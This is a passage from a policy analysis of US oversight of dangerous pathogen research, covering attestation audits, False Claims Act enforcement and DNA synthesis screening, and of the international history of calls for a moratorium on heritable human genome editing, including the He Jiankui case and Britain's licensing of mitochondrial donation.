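The program shows that the government can check private laboratories when a statute authorizes it. But the program regulates the possession of particular organisms, while a pause on gain-of-function research restricts what people do with them. Neither the MERS virus nor the tuberculosis bacterium is on the program's list, so its inspectors would not have seen many of the projects that officials paused in 2014 and 2025. Inspectors also cannot check stocks that nobody has registered, such as the smallpox vials found in 2014 after being forgotten for decades on a federal campus.

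Even registered laboratories can conceal problems from inspectors. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University became infected with *Brucella*, a listed bacterium, and the university did not report it. The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, uncovered the infection the next year through public records requests. The CDC then suspended the university's work with listed agents, and its inspectors found further violations. Texas A&M paid $1 million in 2008. As in the 1970s, outsiders discovered the problem, but this time officials had the legal power to enter the laboratory and stop the work.

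### What the 2026 policy adds

The July 2026 policy relies on signed statements, with heavy consequences for false ones, and does not change the Select Agent Program or create anything like it. The investigator must sign an attestation, and the university must attest that the investigator has classified each proposal correctly, which makes it harder for the university to claim that it never considered the question.

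Funding agencies must keep their records of the attestations for the White House to audit. Each year the independent panel (the ITPRB) may also audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations, those that put a project outside the covered categories, but it is not required to audit any. If agencies sent the panel 10,000 negative attestations in a year, auditing a quarter would mean examining 2,500, or about ten every working day, in addition to reviewing every potential DGOF proposal.

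Four kinds of penalty are available:

- agencies can suspend or end the award;
- they can revoke an institution's other current federal funding;
- they can make a researcher or institution ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years;
- the government can sue under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it.

An agency may treat one researcher's violation as the institution's own, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff. A large university would probably fear losing its federal life-science funding more than any fine.

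The False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from someone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The false statement must also be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. Agencies will require recipients to confirm in their awards that compliance with the DGOF policy is material. This helps the government's case but does not settle it, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government cannot make a requirement material merely by calling it material. Baer adds that nobody yet knows which documents will count, since an attestation, an invoice and a progress report could each imply a promise of compliance.

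The False Claims Act may be most useful for finding breaches. It allows private individuals to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, usually 15 to 30 per cent. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle a case about falsified research data in grant applications and reports. The former laboratory analyst who brought the case received more than $33 million. A technician who knows that an attestation is false now has a legal procedure for reporting it and a financial incentive that did not exist in 1974.

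Whistleblowers would still have to show that the attestation was false and that the signer knew it. The vague wording, which according to Reardon worries even some supporters of tighter rules, makes this difficult because a dishonest investigator who wrote that serious harm was unlikely can defend that as an honest scientific opinion. The government would need contrary evidence, such as an email in which the same investigator predicted that serious harm was likely.

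Researchers who could lose funding for an honest failure to "recognize and report" unexpected DGOF research have reason to watch their results closely. But a researcher who recognises the problem late might not report it, because the report would reveal the delay. Agencies could reduce that risk by promising lighter treatment for people who come forward, as regulators in other fields do.

### What an audit of paperwork can find

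An auditor who compares a negative attestation with the grant application should notice if the application proposes to make a virus spread more easily but the attestation classifies the work as ordinary research. Comparing many files may also show that one university consistently interprets the definition more narrowly than others. These checks are useful, especially when most errors are misunderstandings.

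The chance of catching a deliberately false attestation depends on how many files auditors read and how often they recognise a false attestation when they read one. Suppose investigators file four false attestations in a year and auditors choose files at random. The table gives the chance that auditors catch at least one.

| Share of negative attestations audited | Auditors recognise every false one | Auditors recognise half |
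|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 68 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 19 per cent | 10 per cent |

The assumptions are generous, because an application written to support a false attestation will probably look consistent, and auditors would then recognise far fewer than half of the false attestations. Even a modest chance of being caught can deter a university that would lose five years of funding, though. Auditors could also catch more false attestations by choosing more files from laboratories that work with respiratory viruses, instead of relying entirely on random samples.

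An audit of this kind cannot find an experiment that nobody wrote down. The UCSF team's published paper described only permitted work, and Cline gave a hospital assurances that he did not keep. Detecting such conduct requires examining laboratory notebooks, freezer inventories or animal records, or talking to staff. The annual checks that universities must make cover only projects that the ITPRB has reviewed, and not those with negative attestations, where a concealed breach would most likely be.

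Other records could help check compliance, such as the minutes that NIH now expects biosafety committees to publish. An auditor, journalist or rival scientist could compare what an investigator told the committee with what they attested to a funder. The investigator could lie to both, but would then have to deceive nearby colleagues who know the laboratory.

### Checking the DNA order

Researchers not only describe an experiment on paper but also need physical materials for it. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and refuse suspicious orders.

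Gene synthesis screening began as a voluntary practice. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, private bodies took the first steps after scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and by the mid-2000s they had developed screening software for gene synthesis companies. The federal government later issued guidance, followed in 2024 by a framework that tied screening to research funding but relied largely on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, written for an advocacy group, argued that this left gaps and asked for audits and testing.

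President Trump's May 2025 order also called for a stronger screening policy. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit. Recipients of federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. A supplier qualifies by doing the following:

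- checking every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with a verified screening system;
- confirming who the customer is;
- reporting orders that raise concerns;
- keeping records for at least eight years.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards, will verify the screening systems and test whether they and the suppliers can be fooled. This improves considerably on self-attestation because an outside body will test the screening. New benchtop machines must also block any job that a verified system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. The penalties resemble those in the DGOF policy, including False Claims Act liability and up to five years without federal funding.

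NIH has already set its deadlines, which Harvard Medical School's compliance notices for researchers list as 13 July 2027 for buying DNA and RNA from certified suppliers and 11 October 2027 for equipment. The earlier requirements remain in force until then.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* report, gives several experts' reactions to the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder, though he found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use. It encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back or offer trade-ins, but does not require them to.

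Gronvall's other objection, which matters more for a research moratorium, is that researchers can alter organisms in many ways without ordering new DNA. A laboratory that already holds a virus might therefore break a pause without placing a suspicious order. Screening is better suited to stopping unqualified buyers from obtaining dangerous material. An established virologist with a legitimate reason to buy a flagged sequence would normally receive it, because the supplier checks who the customer is but cannot supervise the later experiment.

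Order records could nevertheless support an audit. If an investigator attests that a project does not involve an extinct virus and the laboratory then orders part of that virus's genome, the two records conflict, and somebody should ask why. Suppliers will have to keep these records for eight years. The DGOF policy does not provide for comparing order records with attestations, but the agencies could add this to their guidance without giving researchers new duties.

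Screening has the same private-sector gap as the DGOF policy. NTI points out that companies serving both federal grantees and private customers may screen everyone, but nothing obliges them to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and may gain business by avoiding it. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will screen all their customers. This seems plausible for large companies, which would find it awkward to run two systems, but the buyers of most concern could buy from suppliers that don't screen.

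Buyers could also order nucleic acids from abroad. In the policy brief *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that American purchasing rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep selling to the United States. Market pressure could therefore spread screening beyond the reach of American law, though it would have little influence on suppliers that sell nothing to American laboratories. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on their own measures.

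Large American nucleic acid synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market. In June 2026 scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping in an open letter, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Members of both parties have introduced bills in the House and the Senate, and NTI wants Congress to combine them and pass the result early in its next session. Such a law would cover sales to private laboratories, and a later president could not withdraw it alone. Research on pathogens that those laboratories already hold would have to be checked in some other way.

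## Human germline editing: repeated calls for a moratorium and no shared review body

Each of the pathogen pauses had the backing of a public funder or of leaders who could speak for a small field. Heritable human genome editing has neither. It needs a consenting couple, an editing tool that most molecular biology laboratories can make, and a fertility clinic, which can be in any country. Very few people have argued that it would be safe to start a pregnancy this way now. The scientists who have called for a halt since 2015 disagree about who should decide when to allow it, and whether it should ever be allowed.

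### Two statements in one month

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, appeared in 2012 and made gene editing much cheaper and easier. By early 2015, geneticists had heard that a Chinese laboratory had tried it on human embryos. That March, two groups published statements a week apart with different recommendations.

In "Don't edit the human germ line", published in *Nature*, Edward Lanphier and four colleagues asked scientists to agree not to modify the DNA of human reproductive cells, even in the laboratory. They feared unpredictable effects on later generations and, according to MedicalBrief's summary of the article, thought that others could exploit the research for non-medical changes. They also worried that a public outcry would damage somatic editing. That fear was reasonable, though Lanphier had an obvious commercial interest in somatic editing. He ran a company that was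 developing somatic treatments and chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represented more than 200 companies and other organisations.

The second group included David Baltimore, Paul Berg and Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing. In *Science*, they strongly discouraged any clinical use but wanted laboratory research to continue, because nobody could judge the tool's safety without it. They also asked for an international meeting, as Berg's committee had in 1974.

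In April Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in China published the experiment behind the rumours. The researchers had edited a gene involved in a blood disorder, using non-viable embryos that hospitals had discarded. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) describes reactions that followed the same split. Many Western scientists condemned the work, while George Daley, a stem cell biologist at Harvard, pointed out that it respected the usual 14-day limit on growing embryos. The Chinese bioethicist Qiu Renzong defended editing embryos as long as they would not be implanted. Most later calls for a moratorium also drew the line at pregnancy, as Baltimore's group and Qiu had.

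### The summit's formula

The American, British and Chinese academies held the first International Summit on Human Genome Editing in Washington in December 2015. Its organising committee wrote that any clinical use of germline editing would be "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was broad societal consensus that the proposed use was appropriate.

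The committee avoided the word "moratorium" and spoke only for itself. It did not name who would decide whether the two conditions had been met. Regulators routinely judge safety, but no institution measures societal consensus, and the committee did not say whether that consensus had to be national or global. A scientist confident in his method and his patients' support could therefore decide on his own that he was acting responsibly.

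Expert opinion then became a little more permissive. According to *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, the US National Academies recommended in 2017 that regulators allow trials, under strict oversight, to prevent severe single-gene disorders, and Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded in 2018 that heritable editing could be ethically acceptable in some circumstances. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a survey of statements published by 2018, found that most organisations opposed heritable editing for the time being and that few would go as far as the National Academies.

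### A regulator that may not open the file

Two weeks after the summit, the US Congress went much further in a clause, or rider, of its annual spending law. Anyone who wants to test a new biological product in people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The rider forbids the FDA to spend money on acknowledging an application that involves an embryo with an intentional heritable change. The law treats such an application as never received, so permission can never take effect, and going ahead without it would be illegal.

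The rider withholds money from the regulator, so it stops a private clinic as effectively as a university, and Congress has never had to pass a law that bans the practice by name. Earlier US pauses withheld money from researchers and so did not stop those with private funds.

But this design has drawbacks. The rider lasts only as long as the spending law, so Congress has to keep renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft spending bill, but the full committee restored it. The rider also keeps the FDA from telling applicants what evidence it would want and from gaining experience in judging that evidence. If other countries had set up a joint review, the FDA could hardly have contributed an opinion on a case. The rider covers mitochondrial donation as well, though Congress did not clearly intend to stop it. John Zhang, a New York doctor, had carried out that procedure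 in Mexico, leading to a birth in 2016. The next year the FDA told him that the rider prevented it from considering his plans.

### How He Jiankui's experiment went undetected

He Jiankui was a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen who also ran biotechnology companies. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. To make their children resistant to HIV, he edited the couples' embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that the virus usually needs to enter cells. The medical case was weak because fertility clinics already had a reliable way to keep a father's HIV from infecting a child at conception.

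Several safeguards should have stopped He Jiankui. A hospital ethics committee was supposed to approve the trial, but The Hastings Center lists a falsified approval among his offences, along with falsified safety data and improper inducements to the couples. His university had given him leave. Investigators in Guangdong province later reported that he had deliberately avoided supervision and raised his own money, so no funder could withhold a grant. He registered the trial in China's clinical trial registry only in November 2018, long after it had begun.

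Colleagues were the remaining safeguard, but according to the news report *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (2019), at least half a dozen scientists knew He Jiankui planned to implant edited embryos or had already done so, and kept quiet because he had asked them to. Emails obtained by the Associated Press show that one of them, a Nobel laureate who advised his company, disapproved when he heard about the pregnancy and asked not to be told more. Stanford University later cleared three of its academics after finding that they had raised serious concerns with He Jiankui directly.

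These scientists kept his confidence, as colleagues often do. They argued with him in private, assumed that somebody in China had authorised the work, and had nowhere obvious to report it. The experiment went ahead even though they knew about it, which weakens the idea, plausible enough for recombinant DNA in 1974, that a close professional community will expose a breach.

The news came out largely because He Jiankui wanted recognition. He had been preparing a scientific paper and a publicity campaign. A reporter at *MIT Technology Review* found his registry documents and published the story on 25 November 2018, just before the second international summit opened in Hong Kong. He then released videos on YouTube, and Cheng (2019) describes him cheerfully announcing the birth of twins, "Lulu and Nana". At the summit he defended the work and disclosed another pregnancy. A reporter would have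 had much less evidence to find if the doctor had wanted only a fee and the patients had wanted privacy.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, the court also revealed that a third edited child had been born. China's 2003 guidelines prohibited clinical use of edited embryos but carried no specific punishment, so prosecutors relied on the general offence of practising medicine without a licence.

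The court did not publish its reasoning. Lei and Qiu (2020), in *Chinese Bioethicists*, complained that even professionals in China learned of the sentence from the state news agency's short, ambiguous report. The prison sentence presumably deterred imitators, but a full judgment would have helped hospitals and universities elsewhere learn which checks He Jiankui had evaded and how.

### China's rules since 2019

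China then legislated quickly. A new article of the Civil Code in 2020 required research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and ethical standards, and an amendment to the Criminal Law that December made it an offence to implant an edited embryo in a person or an animal. Ethics guidelines followed in July 2024. *China's ethics guidelines* (Zhang, 2024) counts them as at least the fourth national version of the prohibition. The committee that wrote the guidelines had lost its administrative role the year before and become a panel of academic experts.

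The 2024 guidelines do not allow clinical research on heritable editing, which they call irresponsible, but they set out when officials might consider it. Researchers would have to resolve the safety questions, and society would have to reach a broad consensus. These conditions are nearly the same as those of the 2015 summit. Zhang interprets the guidelines as a sign of growing official support for genome editing research in general, as do Zou and colleagues.

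The most detailed rules, which govern medical techniques that are new to Chinese clinics, took effect on 1 May 2026. China's State Council (2025), in its *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application*, defined clinical research to include editing eggs, sperm or embryos and then implanting them. It forbade clinical research on any technology that other laws prohibit or that raises major ethical problems. For a hospital that does such research anyway, the penalties include:

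- a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times the illegal gains if these reach 1 million yuan;
- a five-year ban on clinical research of this kind, and possibly the loss of its licence;
- for the people responsible, personal fines and a ban of ten years to life.

Some of the provisions address what went wrong in 2018. Local health departments may enter premises, copy records and seize equipment. They must publish contact details for complaints, protect the identity of people who report violations, and reward those whose reports prove true. A foreign scientist who is told something worrying in confidence now has somewhere to report it, if they know the channel exists and trust it.

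The regulation's weak point is still its reliance on hospitals, whose own committees approve permitted trials. The hospital informs the national health department within five working days. Officials can suspend or end the research, but they do not have to approve it before it starts. *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, an article by Chinese bioethicists in Issues in Science and Technology, had called for provincial and national committees to approve each project too.

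*What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, by the journalist Jane Qiu (2026), describes a girl in Shanghai who died days after receiving a customised, non-heritable gene-editing treatment in March 2025. The hospital had approved the treatment before it had toxicology results showing liver and kidney damage in monkeys, the consent form had not mentioned the possibility of death, and the researchers did not disclose that she had died. A city government investigation confirmed these lapses. The case suggests that hospital committees were little stricter in 2025 than in 2018, but it happened before China's new regulation was in force, so it does not show that the regulation has failed.

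### The 2019 call for five years

In March 2019, four months after the twins' birth became public, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical uses of germline editing. They included Eric Lander, who led the Broad Institute; the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier; and Berg. The head of NIH, Francis Collins, endorsed the call. The moratorium would have covered implanting an edited embryo and creating a child from edited sperm or eggs (Getz and Dellaire 2019, *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*), but not laboratory research or somatic treatments.

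The proposal had two stages. Governments would first pledge not to allow any clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, but would promise to allow a particular use only after taking these steps:

1. It would give public notice that it was considering the use, and allow time, perhaps two years, for international discussion.
2. It would assess openly whether the use was justified, on medical, scientific and ethical grounds.
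3. It would establish that its own people broadly supported going ahead.

An international body, perhaps under the World Health Organization (WHO), would organise the discussion but could not veto a decision. The 18 also asked scientists to pledge publicly to report any unsanctioned efforts they heard about. Lluis Montoliu, a Spanish geneticist, noticed that none of the people who had known of He Jiankui's work had signed, according to *One Week Later*, a survey of reactions by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American campaign group.

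This call went beyond the 2015 statements because it asked governments to act, as Time magazine noted then. It would also have required each country to show that its own people agreed, whereas the summit's formula had not specified whose agreement counted.

Several prominent scientists saw no need for a moratorium. Baltimore, who had organised Asilomar with Berg, agreed that germline editing was neither safe nor medically justified, but said the call for a moratorium turned the issue into "one of semantics". He had earlier called a ban "draconian". Helen O'Neill, a molecular geneticist at University College London, thought national laws already amounted to a global ban and feared a formal moratorium could cost researchers their funding. Jin-Soo Kim of Seoul National University preferred a thorough investigation of He Jiankui and suitable punishment.

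Lander accepted much of this. He agreed that something like a moratorium already existed, found the argument over the word "boring", and admitted that only "international opprobrium" could force a country to comply. But he wanted a public commitment about the next step, and he seems to have been right that existing laws did not provide one. A country that prohibits heritable editing can later allow it without giving notice, and no law requires it to hear objections from abroad.

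The presidents of the American academies and the Royal Society replied the same day. In the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019), they shared the group's concerns and repeated the "irresponsible" wording, but did not endorse a moratorium. They announced an international commission to define the criteria that any proposed trial would have to meet, whereas Lander's group wanted countries to pledge first not to allow any trials.

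No government made the pledge, but an essay in a fertility journal, *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos should not be subject to overly stringent restrictions*, described a five-year international moratorium that had followed the He affair and was about to expire. No such moratorium existed. National laws and professional disapproval had restrained germline editing in those years.

### The staged pathway of 2020

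The International Commission on the Clinical Use of Human Germline Genome Editing had members from ten countries, including China. Its report, published in September 2020, contained 11 recommendations and the most careful plan anyone has produced for a first use. The plan had these stages:

1. A country holds a wide public discussion before deciding whether to consider heritable editing at all, and makes sure it has a regulator capable of overseeing it.
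2. Researchers demonstrate in the laboratory that they can make the intended change in human embryos reliably and without other harmful changes.
3. An international scientific panel assesses whether the method is ready.
4. The national regulator considers proposals, at first only for serious diseases caused by a single gene, and only for couples with little or no other chance of a healthy child genetically related to both of them.
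5. Doctors follow the children's health over the long term, and a second international body gives its advice before any country moves on to a wider class of uses.

The fourth stage leaves very few couples eligible. Most people who carry a disease gene can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. This does not help if, for example, both parents have the same recessive disease, because all their embryos will inherit it. The couples in He Jiankui's experiment would have been refused because HIV is not a genetic disease and they had other ways to have healthy children.

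The plan gives the scientific judgment to one body and the decision to another, which answers the question the 2015 summit left open. Its weakness is that a commission can recommend a panel but cannot create one. Somebody would have had to appoint the members, pay for a secretariat and persuade regulators to wait for the panel's advice. No government had much reason to do this while no regulator was willing to accept an application. Neither international body exists. When the third summit met in London in 2023, its organisers wrote that heritable editing remained unacceptable and that the necessary governance was still not in place.

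### The WHO registry and reporting channel

The WHO had already assembled an 18-member advisory committee by the time of the 2019 call, and the committee first met a few days later. It proposed a global registry of human genome editing research instead of taking up the moratorium. Funders and journal editors would enforce registration by refusing to support or publish unregistered work. In July 2019 the WHO's director-general asked regulators in every country not to allow further clinical work on heritable editing until they had properly considered its implications. The request amounted to a moratorium but had no legal force.

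The committee published its governance framework in July 2021. The framework set out ethical principles and advice for national regulators, and recommended expanding the registry and building a confidential channel for reporting illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe research. The channel was the most direct response to the He case, because it would have given those half a dozen scientists a place to report his work.

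Neither measure has become a check on heritable editing. The WHO started the registry as a pilot in 2019 and fills it from national trial registries, so it depends on researchers registering their trials, and in practice it lists somatic ones. Funders and journal editors can penalise researchers who want grants and publications, but a private clinic may want neither. There is no public record of a case coming to light through the reporting channel. That could mean there is nothing to report, but public records would not have revealed He's work in the summer of 2018 either.

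The WHO could only advise, so each member state was free to adopt or reject the recommendations in its framework. The committee's work ended when it delivered them. Countries could use the framework to help write their own rules, but none had to submit a proposal to an outside body.

### Where the line at pregnancy runs

No single authority set the boundary between editing an embryo for research and using it for a pregnancy. British embryo research law allows scientists to study embryos for up to 14 days under a licence and forbids clinics to implant altered ones. The organisers of the 2015 summit later recommended much the same boundary to the world. In a 2020 survey of 96 countries cited by Zou and colleagues, 11 allowed germline editing in the laboratory, 19 prohibited it, and 56 had no clear policy. No country allowed heritable editing, and 70 had policies against it. The Guardian (2026)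 describes these 70 as having laws against it, but the survey also counted weaker kinds of policy.

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many universities follow, moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to one called "currently not permitted". The change had no practical effect, but the new label implies that heritable editing may be permitted later.

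In the United States the line depends mostly on custom. Another rider, the Dickey–Wicker Amendment, bars federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, so scientists who edit embryos need private funds. No national body reviews this privately funded work. Universities usually send it to their own ethics committees, though no law requires them to. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing specialist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such research in American laboratories.

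In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University released a preprint on base editing in embryos, a technique that changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Its funders included an institute in Prague, a New York foundation and Genomic Prediction, a company that sells genetic tests of embryos. The researchers planned no pregnancies and wrote that clinical use would be premature. Komor nevertheless thought they might have broken the agreement, and feared that the work would open "the floodgates" to enhancement. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objected that the embryos had no harmful mutation to correct, so it was hard to see a medical purpose.

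Early coverage made the results look encouraging because the preprint reported no large deletions. The version published in *Nature* in September was less encouraging. According to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of "Precise" Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, the edit reached every cell of some embryos, and their development seemed normal. But large deletions occurred, though less often than with CRISPR. Unwanted changes also appeared near the edit, and some embryos became mosaics, with different DNA in different cells. High levels of some editors' RNA stopped embryos from developing. Egli said that nobody could safely use the method in the clinic and expected the paper to discourage anyone who wanted to.

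Komor and Egli could both be right. The paper is the best evidence so far that base editing is not ready, and producing that evidence required editing embryos. The commission's second stage requires this kind of study. But a series of such studies, each fixing a problem found in the last, is also how the technique would become usable, whether or not any country had held its public discussion.

A similar experiment in Britain drew far fewer complaints about oversight. The University of Cambridge (2026) reported in June that its scientists and their colleagues had used base editing to study a gene that embryos need early in development. The research had mainly charitable and public funding, and the British system had licensed such work since 2016, so any readers who disliked the research could still tell who had allowed it.

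### Companies, and the call for ten years

Private investors have meanwhile become interested in clinical use. Michigan Public's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025), an NPR report, described this renewed interest in August 2025. Manhattan Genomics, a New York start-up, wants to correct disease mutations in embryos. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in autumn 2025 that it had raised almost $30 million and promised to study safety before attempting any pregnancy. The rider keeps both companies from running a trial in the United States, so critics expect such companies to look for a country with looser rules.

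South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines included a section on heritable editing that many readers took as permission, and that Zou and colleagues found more encouraging than other countries' rules. The national research ethics council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. It has now started a consultation that it could have held before issuing the guidelines, with a national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). The objectors succeeded without any international procedure, but only because the council had stated its intentions in writing and was willing to reconsider.

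On 27 May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on human germline editing. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), Bruce Levine of the University of Pennsylvania said that scientists lacked the tools to make germline editing safe and would lack them "for at least the next 10 years". The groups saw no compelling medical need for it. They wanted stronger national prohibitions, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to the equipment and materials needed. BioNews noted that the declaration has no legal force.

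Lanphier had chaired this same trade alliance ten years earlier, and its members still sell or develop somatic treatments. A scandal over edited babies could damage them, and some would lose customers if parents could prevent a disease before birth. The Columbia results support the groups' scientific case, but these interests make the alliance a poor judge of when the moratorium should end.

The three groups reaffirmed their position in November 2025, after more news about commercial ventures. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* also changed the conditions for ending the moratorium. Under the new conditions, heritable editing should remain off limits until there is robust governance, a compelling medical justification and proof of safety over several generations, starting with monkeys. Monkeys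 take about four years to mature, so a study of even two or three generations could easily take up the ten-year moratorium. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, asked in August for a moratorium lasting "at least the next 10 years", which moves the earliest end from 2035 to 2036.

A Guardian editorial in July 2026 cited a poll suggesting that scientists and the public expect gene-edited people in the near future, and may even welcome them. A poll does not establish a consensus, and people often answer differently once they have heard the objections. Nobody has described what would count as evidence of a consensus, so each side can cite the surveys it prefers.

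| Proposal | What should stop | Until when | Who decides that it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanphier's group, March 2015 | All editing of human reproductive cells, research included | A compelling medical case arises | Nobody named |
| Baltimore's group, March 2015 | Clinical use | Scientists and the public have discussed it | Nobody named |
| First summit, December 2015 | Clinical use | It is safe, and society broadly agrees | Nobody named |
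| Lander's group, March 2019 | Clinical use | About five years, then country by country | Each government, after international discussion |
| International commission, 2020 | Clinical use, except by stages | Each stage is complete | National regulators, advised by two international bodies |
| Three gene therapy groups, 2025 | Clinical use | Ten years, later with conditions added | Nobody named |

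### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Britain has meanwhile allowed one heritable change to human DNA that does not involve editing genes. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children.

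Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, as amended in 2008, prohibits clinics from implanting an egg or embryo with altered DNA, but it allows ministers to propose an exception for serious mitochondrial disease. Ministers proposed one after several expert reviews of the science, an ethical inquiry and a public consultation. The House of Commons approved it in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, a month before Lanphier's article appeared.

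The law then required clinics to have a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the fertility regulator, and its approval for each patient. The HFEA gave a centre in Newcastle the first licence in 2017. It can approve a patient only if there is a significant risk that her child would have a serious mitochondrial disease. It had approved 35 patients by July 2025, when the Newcastle team reported the first eight births, to seven women. All the babies were healthy, and their levels of faulty mitochondrial DNA were either too low to detect or well below the level that usually causes disease.

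Eight births are too few to establish long-term safety, and doctors will have to monitor these children for many years. The team was also slow to share results. The public first learned of any births in 2023, through a freedom of information request by the Guardian. Unlike the germline statements, however, this system made clear who could approve treatment, on what grounds, and for which patients, and a clinic that ignored its decisions would have committed a crime.

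Britain's licensing of mitochondrial donation is a limited precedent for heritable editing, although supporters of editing may see it as proof that careful licensing can work. Mitochondrial donation replaces a small, separate set of genes, so it raises fewer fears about enhancement than editing the nuclear genome would, and its use was narrow from the start. Britain also had a specialist fertility regulator that was more than two decades old, whereas the United States has none. Australia legalised mitochondrial donation in 2022 under its own law, which suggests that other countries can copy the model, but each has to do so separately.

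### Too much, or too little

Some opponents of a moratorium think it would not work, while others think it unwise. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Germline genome editing* that neither a moratorium nor ordinary law, national or international, is likely to achieve its aims. They would rather bring researchers and clinicians together to develop an "informed adaptive consensus" and use existing indirect levers. Such a consensus could change with the science and would not need a treaty. But it relies on the professional community that kept He Jiankui's secret, and would do least to restrain a clinic that doesn't care what that community thinks.

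In the fertility journal essay, a medical ethicist raises the second objection, that tight criteria for trials would stifle a young science that could do a great deal of good. Egli opposes clinical use now but makes the strongest version of the medical argument, that correcting a mutation in a single cell would be far more efficient than correcting it in billions of cells after the disease has appeared. The commission's criteria suggest that few couples would need this, since most can select an unaffected embryo. For those few, though, a permanent prohibition would rule out having a healthy child genetically related to both parents.

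Other critics think a moratorium does not go far enough. The Center for Genetics and Society backed the 2019 call as the minimum necessary step, and expects careful deliberation to lead to a permanent ban. Stop Designer Babies, a British campaign, rejected the call as a way to prepare the public to eventually accept germline editing. Stuart Newman, a developmental biologist at New York Medical College, argued that nobody can engineer embryos predictably and that nobody should ever attempt it on prospective people. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan would accept a moratorium if governments attached substantial penalties to it and paid for public deliberation.

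These critics are right that debate over timing tends to crowd out debate over whether to proceed at all. The 2020 commission had to design a pathway to clinical use, a task that tends to assume editing will eventually go ahead. The critics' claim that there is no medical need is strong for most families but not for all, and Newman's claim about predictability could weaken as the tools improve. Better tools would not answer the social objection that wealthy parents would move from preventing disease to choosing traits, and that disabled people would be treated worse as a result.

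Campaigners for a permanent ban can already cite the Oviedo Convention, a binding European agreement on human rights and medicine. *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Andorno, Baylis and colleagues, 2020) counts more than 50 countries whose laws or regulations forbid heritable modification, including 29 that have ratified the convention. In October 2026 two American bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, again asked for enforceable standards with credible international oversight (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026). The convention shows how hard that would be. It has been open for signature since 1997, but it leaves penalties to each country, and China, Britain and the United States, where scientists have done much of the embryo editing so far, have not ratified it.

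## Why some review frameworks lasted and others were replaced

The NIH Guidelines for recombinant DNA research turned 50 in June 2026. By July, officials had replaced every US policy on dangerous pathogens written between 2012 and 2024.

| Framework | Began | Status in December 2026 | Length | Legal basis |
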